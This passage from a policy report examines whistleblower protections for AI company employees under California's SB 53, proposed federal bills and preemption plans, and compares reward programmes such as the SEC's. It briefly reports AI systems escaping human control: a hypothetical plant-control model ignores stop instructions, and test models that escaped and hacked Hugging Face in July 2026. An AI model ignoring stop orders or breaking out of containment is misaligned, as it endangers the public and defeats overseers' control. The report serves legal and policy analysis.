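Section 1102.5 protects employees who report breaches of any of these duties, whether or not they work on safety. LawAI considered this SB 53's main success. Even if the danger itself falls below the threshold, Bullock and Arnold's evaluator can use section 1102.5 to report a large developer that lied about following its framework when it tested the model.

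The duties also help with a problem in OpenAI's internal policy, which treats a skipped test as misconduct only if the team skipped it intentionally. SB 53 requires the company to comply with its framework, so an employee who finds a required test missing can report it without knowing why it was skipped.

The weakness is that each company writes its own framework. An employee can easily tell when a company has broken a promise to run a named test before every release, but almost nothing would violate a promise to "consider appropriate testing". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, lists the level of detail in these frameworks, which will also determine how much staff can report, among the main choices California still has to make.

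### Four people who see the same hazard

Suppose a large frontier developer sells a model that helps run a chemical plant. Tests show that it sometimes ignores the operators' instructions to stop a process, and that this could cause an explosion. The company's framework does not cover the problem, and the company has broken no other law.

Four people have seen the test results: a safety evaluator whose job is to assess the risk of losing control of models, a product engineer who builds the plant's software, a contractor from an outside testing firm, and someone who left the company's safety team last month. The table shows whether the law would protect each of them if they told the attorney general, depending on whether they expect an explosion to seriously injure 60 people or 40. The last column assumes instead that the framework did forbid the release of a model that failed this test.

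| Person | 60 injured, no rule broken | 40 injured, no rule broken | 60 or 40 injured, framework broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | Yes | No | Yes |
| Product engineer | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Outside contractor | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| Former employee | Unclear | No | Unclear |

The evaluator has a covered job, and the forecast of 60 injuries puts the risk above the threshold. The engineer has seen the same results but probably does not have a covered job, though a court might disagree if it read the definition broadly. The Labor Code protects employees, so the contractor would have to persuade a court that they were really an employee. LawAI thought this was possible for people who work full time for one company on long contracts.

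A former employee can sue if the company dismissed them for a report they made while working there. If they report only after leaving, their main fear is that the company will enforce a confidentiality agreement against them. Section 1107.1 forbids this against covered employees but does not specify whether they remain covered after leaving.

If the forecast is 40 injuries, nobody is protected for reporting the danger alone. In practice, the evaluator's position may be better than it appears in the table, because the legal test is whether there is a material risk of harming more than 50 people. No forecast is exact, and a forecast of 40 may leave a real chance of 60 or 80. An evaluator in this position should report the range and the likelihood of the higher numbers, not just the best estimate.

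If the company has broken its framework, the engineer is fully protected for reporting the breach, regardless of the number of injuries, but the contractor gains almost no protection.

### How the bill became narrower

SB 53 started out mainly as a whistleblower bill. Senator Scott Wiener wrote it after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as of March 2025. It protected every employee of a company that had trained a model with at least $100 million worth of computing power, but did not yet require companies to publish frameworks and safety reports. Its threshold for harm was more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, twice the number in the final law, but it counted cyberattacks directed by people as well as autonomous ones.

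The bill's sponsors, including Encode, wanted to give AI company staff essentially the same protection as workers in older industries, where a safety hazard usually breaks a rule.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. It credited whistleblowers with exposing misconduct and identifying systemic risks. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the report favoured protecting contractors and other third parties as well as employees. In *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*, AIWI welcomed the attention to whistleblowing but thought the recommendations fell short of international best practice.

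Wiener drew on the report to add the transparency duties in July, which he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. An amendment weakened the bill on 29 August, and legislators rewrote dozens more lines by 5 September. The final text limited the danger provision to people in safety roles and dropped coverage of contractors. It also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and added the exemption for federal activity. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

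It is hard to find out who asked for which change. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came from talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said he could not recall many details. The legislature released letters in which opponents objected strongly to the early whistleblower protections, but withheld Wiener's direct correspondence.

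Sunny Gandhi of Encode said that companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm from insiders revealing proprietary information. He thought that if too many people qualified for protection, far more might use it unfairly against the companies. This is a better argument for limiting who may receive a report than for limiting who may make one, because the attorney general can keep a contractor's information confidential just as easily as a safety evaluator's.

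### Whether the protection is an illusion

The Public Press concluded in December 2025 that SB 53 gives a misleading impression of broad protection. It compared the law with federal rules for aviation, motor vehicles and railways, which protect contractors as well as employees and cover hazards of any size. Rules in those industries had protected reports about legal practices for years, though Wiener had called doing so a "very bold new step". LawAI made a similar point about New York's law, which can protect someone who reports a threat of significant harm to just one person.

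Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy said that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove that a risk would cause the required amount of damage. The employee actually needs only reasonable cause to believe that the risk exists, but the law will still look that demanding to a nervous engineer. LawAI also feared that the threshold would discourage people from reporting, because nobody can calculate the harm from a new kind of AI failure with much confidence. Risks can also fall outside the threshold for arbitrary reasons. If a model's bad advice might kill hundreds of people one at a time, that risk would not qualify, because the deaths would not come from a single incident.

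Luskin objected to the federal exemption by citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful but seriously damaged people's health. By 2025 the Defense Department had agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so the exemption may exclude some of the most dangerous uses of their models from SB 53's coverage.

A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk before anything has happened, and any employee can report a violation of the company's framework as soon as it occurs. One of the Public Press's main criticisms, that staff generally have no protection until someone has been hurt, is therefore wrong. The Public Press based it on the fact that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, but that list determines whose job is covered, not what they can report.

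Defenders of the law rely mostly on this second right. Ganz and Koch called the rights to report catastrophic risk unprecedented, and thought the state could make up for much of the law's poor drafting by applying it well. Their main complaint was that employees have to risk their careers to warn the state in time. A company must publish an assessment when it releases a model, but it need not tell the state about a new danger it discovers afterwards until harm occurs.

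They hoped the attorney general's office would learn enough about AI to act on such reports. LawAI was less sure it could, because the office has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. A covered employee might therefore report a catastrophic risk and keep their job without the report leading to any action.

LawAI's further criticism, that people who report to the state lack confidentiality, is partly unfair. Existing law requires officials to keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during the initial review, and the California Legislature exempted covered employees' reports from public records requests. But neither rule clearly guarantees confidentiality once a full investigation begins.

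It is fair to call SB 53's protections "illusory" for contractors, and almost as fair for engineers outside safety teams who see a danger that breaks no rule. But an employee with evidence that the company is violating its own framework now has a law to cite, a state official who can enforce it, and a good chance of winning a retaliation case.

### The first year

Every year from January 2027, the attorney general must give the legislature and governor anonymised figures on reports from covered employees. Until the first figures are published, there is no official count of how many people have used the new right.

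Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI relies on older law, but it shows how uncertain SB 53's definition of a covered employee is. Сизов (2026), in *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*, reported that Kim led work on post-training tools and later worked on reassessing Grok's political bias and discriminatory tendencies. Neither job clearly involves the risk of critical safety incidents. If xAI fired him today for warning that Grok could help spread weapons of mass destruction, he might not qualify for protection, even though SB 53 lists that kind of danger.

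In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing escaped and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the attack, but according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, the law had not required it to. An employee who told the state that OpenAI had failed to report the attack as required might therefore have been wrong about the law, and would have had to argue that the mistake was reasonable. The employee could also have looked for a breach of OpenAI's framework, or tried to show that the escape revealed a catastrophic risk.

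In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models in training and testing. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. If the legislature also required developers to report such conduct, any employee could tell the authorities when a company failed to report it.

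In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. At the end of September, he announced a subpoena to OpenAI and said his office was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry was complying with state law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November, he sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

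The same month, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the state's unfair competition law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI did not discover the Hugging Face attack until days after it happened, and that other companies' models have also acted without human control.

Both suits arose from attacks and intrusions rather than the treatment of an employee, but they may still depend on what employees know, such as who saw the first alarm and whether anyone had warned that the monitoring was too weak. Any OpenAI employee who thinks the company broke the law can give that information to Bonta's office under section 1102.5.

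## Proposed federal protections in the United States

Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. It would protect AI staff anywhere in the country who report a serious danger, even if their employer has broken no law. Congress has not passed it. In June 2026, Grassley and his Democratic co-sponsor Chris Coons proposed adding nearly the same text to the annual defence bill. The same month, two House members proposed weaker protections in a package that would also override state AI laws.

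### Who and what the Senate bill covers

The Senate bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors paid by any business, whatever its size, revenue or computing power. SB 53 gives its right to report danger only to staff whose jobs involve critical safety incidents. Under the Senate bill, a product engineer would have the same rights as a safety evaluator.

They could report any of the following:

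- a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system

They need only reasonably believe that the conduct fits one of these descriptions, so a sensible mistake would not cost them protection.

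The bill would protect employees who report a problem to a supervisor, or to a colleague who they reasonably believe can investigate or fix it. Outside the company, they could report to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. The bill would also protect people who help with an official investigation, but not people who go to the press.

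Employers could not dismiss, demote, threaten, harass or blacklist someone for making these reports. The ban would also protect former employees, so a company could not punish a former researcher by warning other employers not to hire them.

### The danger standard

Congress first used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" in 1978 to protect federal employees, and kept it in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. The best-known case on its meaning concerns Teresa Chambers, who lost her job as chief of the US Park Police after telling The Washington Post in 2003 that a shortage of officers was putting the public at risk. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court said judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Chambers eventually won her job back.

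*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) stresses that courts have not required a catastrophe to be imminent before an employee can speak. But the Chambers test favours warnings about the near future, which is consistent with Bullock and Arnold's doubts about whether the phrase would cover highly speculative fears.

A 2013 law uses the same phrase to protect employees of federal contractors. Several frontier developers do government work, but it is uncertain whether the law covers a danger unrelated to the contract. Newsroom America reported that the House had scheduled for 30 November 2026 a bill to expand contractors' protections.

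Under the Senate bill, reporting a danger is protected only if the company also failed to respond to it appropriately, a condition that the law for federal employees lacks. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) found no precedent for this condition in federal whistleblower law. They argued that it requires employees to establish two things instead of one, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. They want Congress to delete the condition.

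An employee would need only a reasonable belief that the company's response to a danger was inadequate, so the condition is easier to meet than it sounds. It is a bigger problem for the first person to notice a danger. If nobody else knew about it, the company has not yet had a chance to respond and so may not have failed to. A manager who fired that employee the same day could argue that the report was not about a failure.

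### From the complaint to the courtroom

Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, places the bill in a long series of whistleblower laws for single industries, including nuclear power in 1978, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. It borrows its procedure from the airline law:

1. The employee files a complaint with the Labor Department. The airline law allows 90 days for this, and the Senate bill does not set a longer period.
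2. The employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, and the burden of proof then shifts to the company, as it does under section 1102.5 in California.
3. If the department finds reasonable cause to believe the employee, it can order the company to take them back while the case continues.
4. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, and the employee has not delayed the case in bad faith, the employee can sue in federal court and have a jury trial.

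The bill sets separate time limits for the lawsuit: six years from the retaliation or three years from when the employee learned the key facts, and never more than ten years. Gitau and colleagues interpret this to mean that the later of the first two deadlines applies. These limits could mislead people, because someone who misses the 90-day deadline for the complaint would normally never reach court.

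An employee who wins would get the job back with full seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could take these rights away, and an employer could not force the employee into arbitration first. SB 53 does not mention back pay and allows arbitration agreements.

The ban on waivers also applies to non-disclosure agreements. A clear federal rule would make employees who know about it less afraid of a lawsuit. To protect employees who don't know about it, Gitau and colleagues would also forbid companies to use agreements that discourage reporting. The SEC's rules already do this for reports about securities.

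### Gaps in the Senate bill

AIWI and CARMA support the bill, but their analysis lists several groups and situations it would miss.

The bill would not protect outside evaluators, such as researchers at METR, from retaliation by the company whose model they test, because they don't work for that company. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They point out that narrow definitions caused problems under Sarbanes-Oxley. By 2010 the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress then extended the law to subsidiaries.

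The bill covers only breaches of federal law, though most of the new rules for frontier developers come from states. An employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would have to rely on California law for protection. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the bill to cover violations of state AI laws and reports to state regulators. The current text may already cover reports to state regulators, because it refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without specifying that the agency must be federal.

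**Penalties.** A company that retaliated would have to compensate the employee but would not be fined. AIWI and CARMA suggest fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for each violation, and prison sentences for managers who retaliate deliberately. A company with revenue of $5 billion could be fined up to $50 million per violation. According to the analysis, a payout of about $600,000 would hardly matter to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation.

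Doubling an employee's back pay provides less compensation if a court counts only salary. Judges have disagreed about whether an employee can recover unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues propose naming equity in the bill so that recovery does not depend on how a particular judge rules.

They also propose copying California's 90-day presumption of retaliation and protecting workers whose visas depend on their employer, as well as people who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal. Another proposal would protect public disclosure when official channels have failed or serious danger is imminent. A further proposal would let a court or agency intervene before a case ends, though the airline procedure already allows temporary reinstatement.

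Luskin would also protect reports that a company has broken its own safety procedures. She gives the example of OpenAI's rushed tests of GPT-4o in 2024. No federal law required those tests, so an employee would have had to argue that rushing them created a substantial and specific danger. SB 53 has since required large developers to follow their published frameworks, but a federal rule would also help staff in states without such a law.

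### Objections to the bill

Some of the bill's language is vague. It does not define an "appropriate" response, and its definition of AI covers almost any software that learns from data. An exception is meant to exclude common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors, but it is harder to apply now that companies build powerful models into office software. A court would have to decide whether the bill covers a dangerous flaw in such a product. It might, because another part of the definition covers machine learning in general.

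Bullock and Arnold acknowledged that a very broad law could let a disgruntled employee take a company's technical secrets to a competitor, but they thought the bill avoided this by limiting who can receive a report. The bill also protects only a "lawful act", which gives companies some further security but leaves employees unsure whether they may copy evidence such as a test log.

The bill does not mention classified information, even though some frontier developers work for the military and any member of Congress can receive a report. An engineer who sent classified test results to the wrong office could commit a crime and lose the bill's protection. Congress could fix this by naming recipients with the right clearance, as it has for intelligence staff. The bill is also meant to protect national security, by helping officials learn about lapses that could let a foreign government steal a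 model.

Bullock and Arnold pointed out that the bill requires no paperwork or safety measures from employers, only that they not retaliate. But any employer that dismisses a poor performer who once raised an AI concern, whether it is a ten-person business or Google, might have to defend that decision to a high standard of proof. In *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, the law firm Fisher Phillips advised employers to pay attention to how the House package would affect their treatment of workers who raise AI concerns.

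### The defence amendment and the rival drafts

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, so an amendment to it has a better chance of becoming law than a separate bill. But the Senate does not vote on every amendment, and the Congressional Record shows that it set aside other amendments Grassley offered to the same bill that month. Sayidali and colleagues called the Grassley–Coons amendment "nearly identical" to the original bill. They said the amendment added contractors, but the original already covers them.

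The House package was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office describes remedies much like those in the Senate bill, including double back pay, but the draft protects only reports of lawbreaking. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act among the bills that the package incorporates. Obernolte had already sponsored that bill, which includes the danger standard that the draft omits.

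Bullock (2026) called this omission a serious defect in *Congress Should Do Something*. California, where most frontier AI staff work, already protects reports of lawbreaking, so the federal version would add little there. Trahan's office told critics it might be willing to fix the problem. Her *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) presented the package as raising leading state whistleblower laws to a national standard. That description is hard to reconcile with the omission, because both SB 53 and New York's whistleblower law protect some reports of danger.

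In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, with their rules for frontier developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, lists no whistleblower section. The representatives may have decided to leave the subject to the House version of the Senate bill, since it is still available.

On 16 October, Politico published Anthropic's own draft bill, which the company had been circulating among lawmakers. The bill would require outside evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Neither that article nor *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) mentions any protection for employees who report such a risk.

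| Proposal | Protects reports of danger when no law is broken? | Overrides state frontier AI laws? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes | No | In a Senate committee since May 2025 |
| Defence bill amendment | Yes | No | Submitted in June 2026; not known to have passed |
| Great American AI Act | No | Yes, for three years | Discussion draft; its frontier rules became the FRONTIER Act |
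| FRONTIER Act | No whistleblower section | Yes | In House committees since July 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | None reported | Yes | Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording on state laws |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action on the bill after its referral to committee. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

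### A model that might break out

Sayidali and colleagues asked what would have happened if an employee had foreseen the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. According to Lau and colleagues, The New York Times reported in late September that OpenAI employees had warned of weak oversight of model testing and that executives had dismissed their concerns to keep releases on schedule.

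Suppose an engineer in California runs the test environment at a large frontier developer. A model is due to take a hacking test next week, and the engineer finds a flaw that could let the model reach other organisations' computers. Neither the law nor the company's framework forbids the test. The engineer warns a manager, who decides to go ahead anyway. The engineer then tells a federal agency, and the company fires them.

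Under section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken a law. The engineer would probably lose, because the escape has not happened and a company that runs a careless test may lack the intent that computer crime laws usually require. In New York, the same engineer could rely on a state law that protects reports of danger.

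SB 53 comes closer to protecting the engineer. The engineer's job is to keep models contained, so they are probably a covered employee, and a model evading its developer's control is one of the dangers the law lists. But the engineer would have to foresee harm large enough to count as catastrophic under the law. An attack like the one on Hugging Face probably would not, so the engineer would need evidence that the next escape could be far worse.

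The Senate bill gives the engineer the best chance. The danger is near and concrete, and the manager's decision to go ahead is evidence that the company failed to respond. The company could still argue that a break-in at another technology firm does not threaten public safety, public health or national security. The engineer should explain what the model could reach, because access to a hospital or a government network would make the case much stronger. If the flaw could also let someone acquire the model itself, the engineer could report a security lapse without showing a danger to the public or a failure to respond.

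The result might be different if the company had fired the engineer immediately after the first warning:

| Law or proposal | Fired after first warning the manager | Fired after the manager went ahead and the engineer told an agency | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Probably not protected | Probably not protected | No suspected violation |
| SB 53 | Only if the risk is catastrophic | Only if the risk is catastrophic | Size of the harm |
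| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Unclear | Probably protected | Whether the company failed to respond to a public danger |
| Great American AI Act draft | Not protected | Not protected | No violation of federal law |

Deleting the condition about the company's response would settle most of the doubt about the first warning. It would also encourage the engineer to speak while there was still time to fix the flaw.

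### What preemption would trade

In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a plan that would have stopped states from regulating AI and replaced their rules with almost nothing. The idea of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, returned that winter. In response, ten whistleblower and transparency groups wrote to congressional leaders, joined by individuals including Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton. Their letter, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), supported the AI Whistleblower Protection Act but rejected any deal that offered it in exchange for preemption. They argued that without state AI rules, insiders would be left with "the right to report violations of laws that no longer exist".

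That is a strong argument against preempting state rules without replacing them, but the 2026 proposals would create federal duties. Bullock noted that the Great American AI Act copies some of SB 53's transparency rules almost word for word. An employee in California who found that a company had skipped a required test could still report a breach, since section 1102.5 covers federal law as well as state law.

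Some employees might even be better off under either House proposal. Bullock observed that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only briefly and in general terms. Both proposals would let federal officials set minimum standards for such frameworks, which could give xAI's staff more to report.

The Great American AI Act would put the right to report danger at risk by overriding state laws "specifically regulating" AI development, a phrase Congress has not used in earlier preemption laws. Bullock expected courts to look at a law's practical effect as well as its wording. On that test, SB 53's ban on retaliation might survive, because a company can obey it without changing how it trains a model. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a document about the draft that says whistleblower standards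 "belong" at the federal level. A company could use that to argue that Congress meant to replace the California ban. If a court agreed, safety staff would lose their right to report catastrophic risks and gain only another protection for reporting lawbreaking.

The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower, stopping states from imposing their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting but leaving generally applicable laws alone. Because retaliation is not one of the preempted subjects, California's ban on it has a better chance of surviving, even though the official summary names SB 53 as a target. SB 53's anonymous internal process may be more vulnerable, because a company could call it a form of incident reporting.

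Bullock was more concerned about the laws that states would otherwise pass over the following three years. One example is OpenAI's August 2026 proposal to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing. If California adopted it, the engineer in the breakout case might have a specific rule to cite. The Great American AI Act would probably block such an extension, since the bill defines development to include training and testing before release.

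The Senate bill would not override any state law, so employees would lose no state protections if Congress passed it on its own. If Congress insists on preempting state law, combining federal safety duties with the Senate bill would protect insiders much better than the Great American AI Act's whistleblower section. Staff who reported a breach of the new duties could win double back pay, and the engineer could report the flaw without having to identify a law the company had broken.

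## What whistleblower programmes in other industries have achieved

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would compensate staff who suffer retaliation but would not pay anyone for information, as Luskin points out. US regulators already pay for information about securities fraud and car safety, and the government rewards people who expose fraud against it. These programmes bring in useful reports and seem to deter some fraud, but they depend on conditions that are mostly missing at AI companies.

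### Thirty famous cases

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines past whistleblowers in other fields to work out what a government office for AI whistleblowers should offer. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, a US nonprofit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the employer and the report.

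Some figures are ranges because the sources were unclear about some cases. For example, at least 57 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and the figure rises to 67 percent if all the unclear cases involved it too.

Like AIWI's case studies, the sample contains only cases that became public. All of these whistleblowers also eventually got their reports heard. The table shows how this selection probably affects the main figures.

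| Finding | Share of the 30 cases | Likely effect of the selection |
|---|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% | Uncertain: a dismissal attracts reporters, but people whom retaliation silenced are missing |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% | Probably too high: a person with noble motives makes a better story |
| Had a financial motive | 27% | Probably too low: reward programmes keep recipients' names secret |
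| Sought anonymity | 13% | Too low: people who stay anonymous rarely become famous |
| Made their first report outside the organisation | 50% | Probably too high: problems that a company fixes quietly seldom make the news |
| Made their last report outside the organisation | Over 80% | Too high, for the same reason |

Beri and Baker defend the figure on moral motives by pointing out that they compared several accounts of each case. They also cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers who named integrity, altruism and justice as their main reasons, even though all of them had filed lawsuits that could have made them rich. Moral and financial motives can coexist, and at least a third of the 30 seem to have held a grudge as well.

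The 27 percent figure for financial motives is weak evidence of what rewards could do, because only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. The move from internal to external reports is easier to believe, since research on less famous whistleblowers has found the same pattern.

The retaliation was often severe. Employers unjustly dismissed at least 20 percent of the whistleblowers, and the careers of between 43 and 57 percent suffered. At least four people received death threats, three of whom worked for private companies.

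At least 40 percent of the whistleblowers in the sample spoke up despite doubting that anyone would act on their report, almost as many as feared retaliation. AIWI's survey found similar doubts among staff at frontier developers. A law against retaliation would not remove these doubts. The whistleblower sample includes nobody who kept quiet, so it can't show what makes people decide to speak.

### How the SEC pays for information

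The best-known reward programme belongs to the SEC, which has run it since 2011. It works in five steps:

1. **Tip.** Someone sends the SEC written information about a possible breach of securities law. The person can be an employee or an outsider, and can stay anonymous.
2. **Investigation.** Staff review the tip and pass it to investigators if it is specific and credible. It may start a new case or help with an existing one.
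3. **Sanction.** If the case ends in monetary sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice, and people who sent tips have 90 days to claim an award.
4. **Award.** The SEC decides how much the information helped and grants between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects. It can pay more to people who first used their company's internal channel, and less to those who delayed or took part in the misconduct.
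5. **Payment.** The money comes from a fund that wrongdoers' sanctions finance, so harmed investors lose nothing.

If the SEC orders a company to pay $20 million and the company pays in full, the whistleblower receives between $2 million and $6 million. If the company goes bankrupt after paying $5 million, the award falls to between $500,000 and $1.5 million. In that case the whistleblower would probably get $1.5 million, because the rules presume an award of 30 percent of the money collected when the largest possible award is $5 million or less. If the company pays nothing, the whistleblower receives nothing. This happened in September 2025 to someone who had saved investigators a great deal of time, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

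A famous award requires a very large case. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026) describes a payment in April to someone who exposed a company that had misled investors. Because awards are capped at 30 percent of sanctions, the sanctions in that case must have been at least $167 million.

The programme had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people by September 2024, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). It awarded just over $60 million to 48 people the following year. In the fiscal year that began in October 2025, it had awarded $88 million by August, bringing the total to more than $2.3 billion. Wang (2026) calculated in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* that nearly 90 percent of that $88 million went to three people.

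Wang quotes Stephen Kohn of the National Whistleblower Center, who calls the smaller awards "self-defeating" because only large ones persuade senior executives to come forward. But annual totals depend heavily on a few cases. The $600 million awarded in 2023 included a single payment of $279 million, so a lower total doesn't prove that the SEC has become less generous.

Luskin notes that OpenAI whistleblowers alleged in a 2024 complaint to the SEC that the company's agreements had made staff give up any whistleblower compensation. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

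### Whether rewards draw staff away from internal channels

The SEC's figures suggest that most staff still report problems internally when they could earn millions from a regulator, although companies have long worried that they would not. The SEC (2021) reported that about 60 percent of award recipients in fiscal 2021 were current or former insiders. More than 75 percent of those insiders had raised the problem internally first, or understood that their supervisor or compliance staff already knew about it. In 2015 the equivalent figure was about 80 percent, according to Crowell & Moring's *2015 SEC Whistleblower Report Highlights Successes and Trends*.

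These numbers include people who said nothing internally because they thought the company already knew, and they cover only whistleblowers whose information led to an award. The SEC no longer publishes the figure, as JD Supra noted, so the public can't tell whether it has changed.

The share of whistleblowers who report internally first is lower under the False Claims Act, a federal law that lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) found that only half of these whistleblowers had reported internally before going to the government. Internal reporting was less common at companies with weak governance, which were also less likely to investigate complaints and more likely to retaliate. Many of those who went straight to the government may therefore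 have been right to distrust the internal channel.

### The evidence that rewards work

Luskin cites government figures showing that whistleblowers' tips accounted for nearly $53 billion, or about 70 percent, of the money the United States recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023. These figures show how much the government relies on whistleblowers, but not how many of them would have come forward without a reward.

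*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), a later version of the False Claims Act study, examines what happened when appeals court decisions increased the financial incentive to sue. People filed more lawsuits, and the government investigated them for longer and joined a larger share of them. A larger share also ended in a settlement. If bigger rewards had mainly attracted people with weak claims, those shares should have fallen.

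Deterrence is harder to measure, because nobody can count the frauds that managers decided against. The SEC's reward programme also applied to every listed company at almost the same time, so there was no obvious comparison group. The accounting researchers Berger and Lee used companies whose shares were held by the pension funds of certain states. Those states had already passed their own False Claims Acts, which rewarded people who reported fraud affecting the state's pension investments. These companies had therefore faced paid whistleblowers for years, while others first faced them when the federal programme began.

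Berger and Lee compared the two groups using a score that estimates the risk of fraud from a company's accounts. The newly exposed companies' scores fell by up to 22 percent, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work*. In earlier work on the state laws alone, Lee estimated that they reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7 percent. Both studies found a reduction, which makes the deterrent effect more credible, though the score detects warning signs rather than proven fraud.

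Neither result separates the effect of rewards from the effect of protection. The federal law that created the SEC programme also banned retaliation and required the agency to keep whistleblowers' identities secret, so the rewards, the ban or the secrecy could have worried managers. From 2011 to September 2024, the SEC brought only five cases over retaliation, compared with 32 over attempts to stop people from reporting, such as restrictive agreements. The case for protecting AI staff without offering them rewards, as the Senate bill would, therefore rests more on fairness and on what whistleblowers say they fear than on measured results.

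Very large rewards may also do harm. The McCombs School of Business's *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a mathematical model by the researchers Zheng and Nan, in which a manager who discovers a safety flaw decides whether to tell a worker, who could then fix or report it. The manager shares the information when the reward is moderate but keeps quiet when it is very large, so the flaw remains. The model has not been tested on real companies, but Joshua Achiam's objection to the Right to Warn letter was based on a similar worry.

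### False and trivial reports

Reward programmes attract many useless reports. Two people sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips the SEC received in fiscal 2025, and the same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Other people claim awards for cases they had nothing to do with. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three frivolous claims, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025.

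Honest tips can also be rejected, so the number of rejected tips does not show how many were false. Only 30 percent of the False Claims Act cases that Dey and colleagues first studied ended in a settlement, and they thought this might mean that many allegations were meritless. They later found that larger rewards raised the share that settled, which suggests that the problem is less serious.

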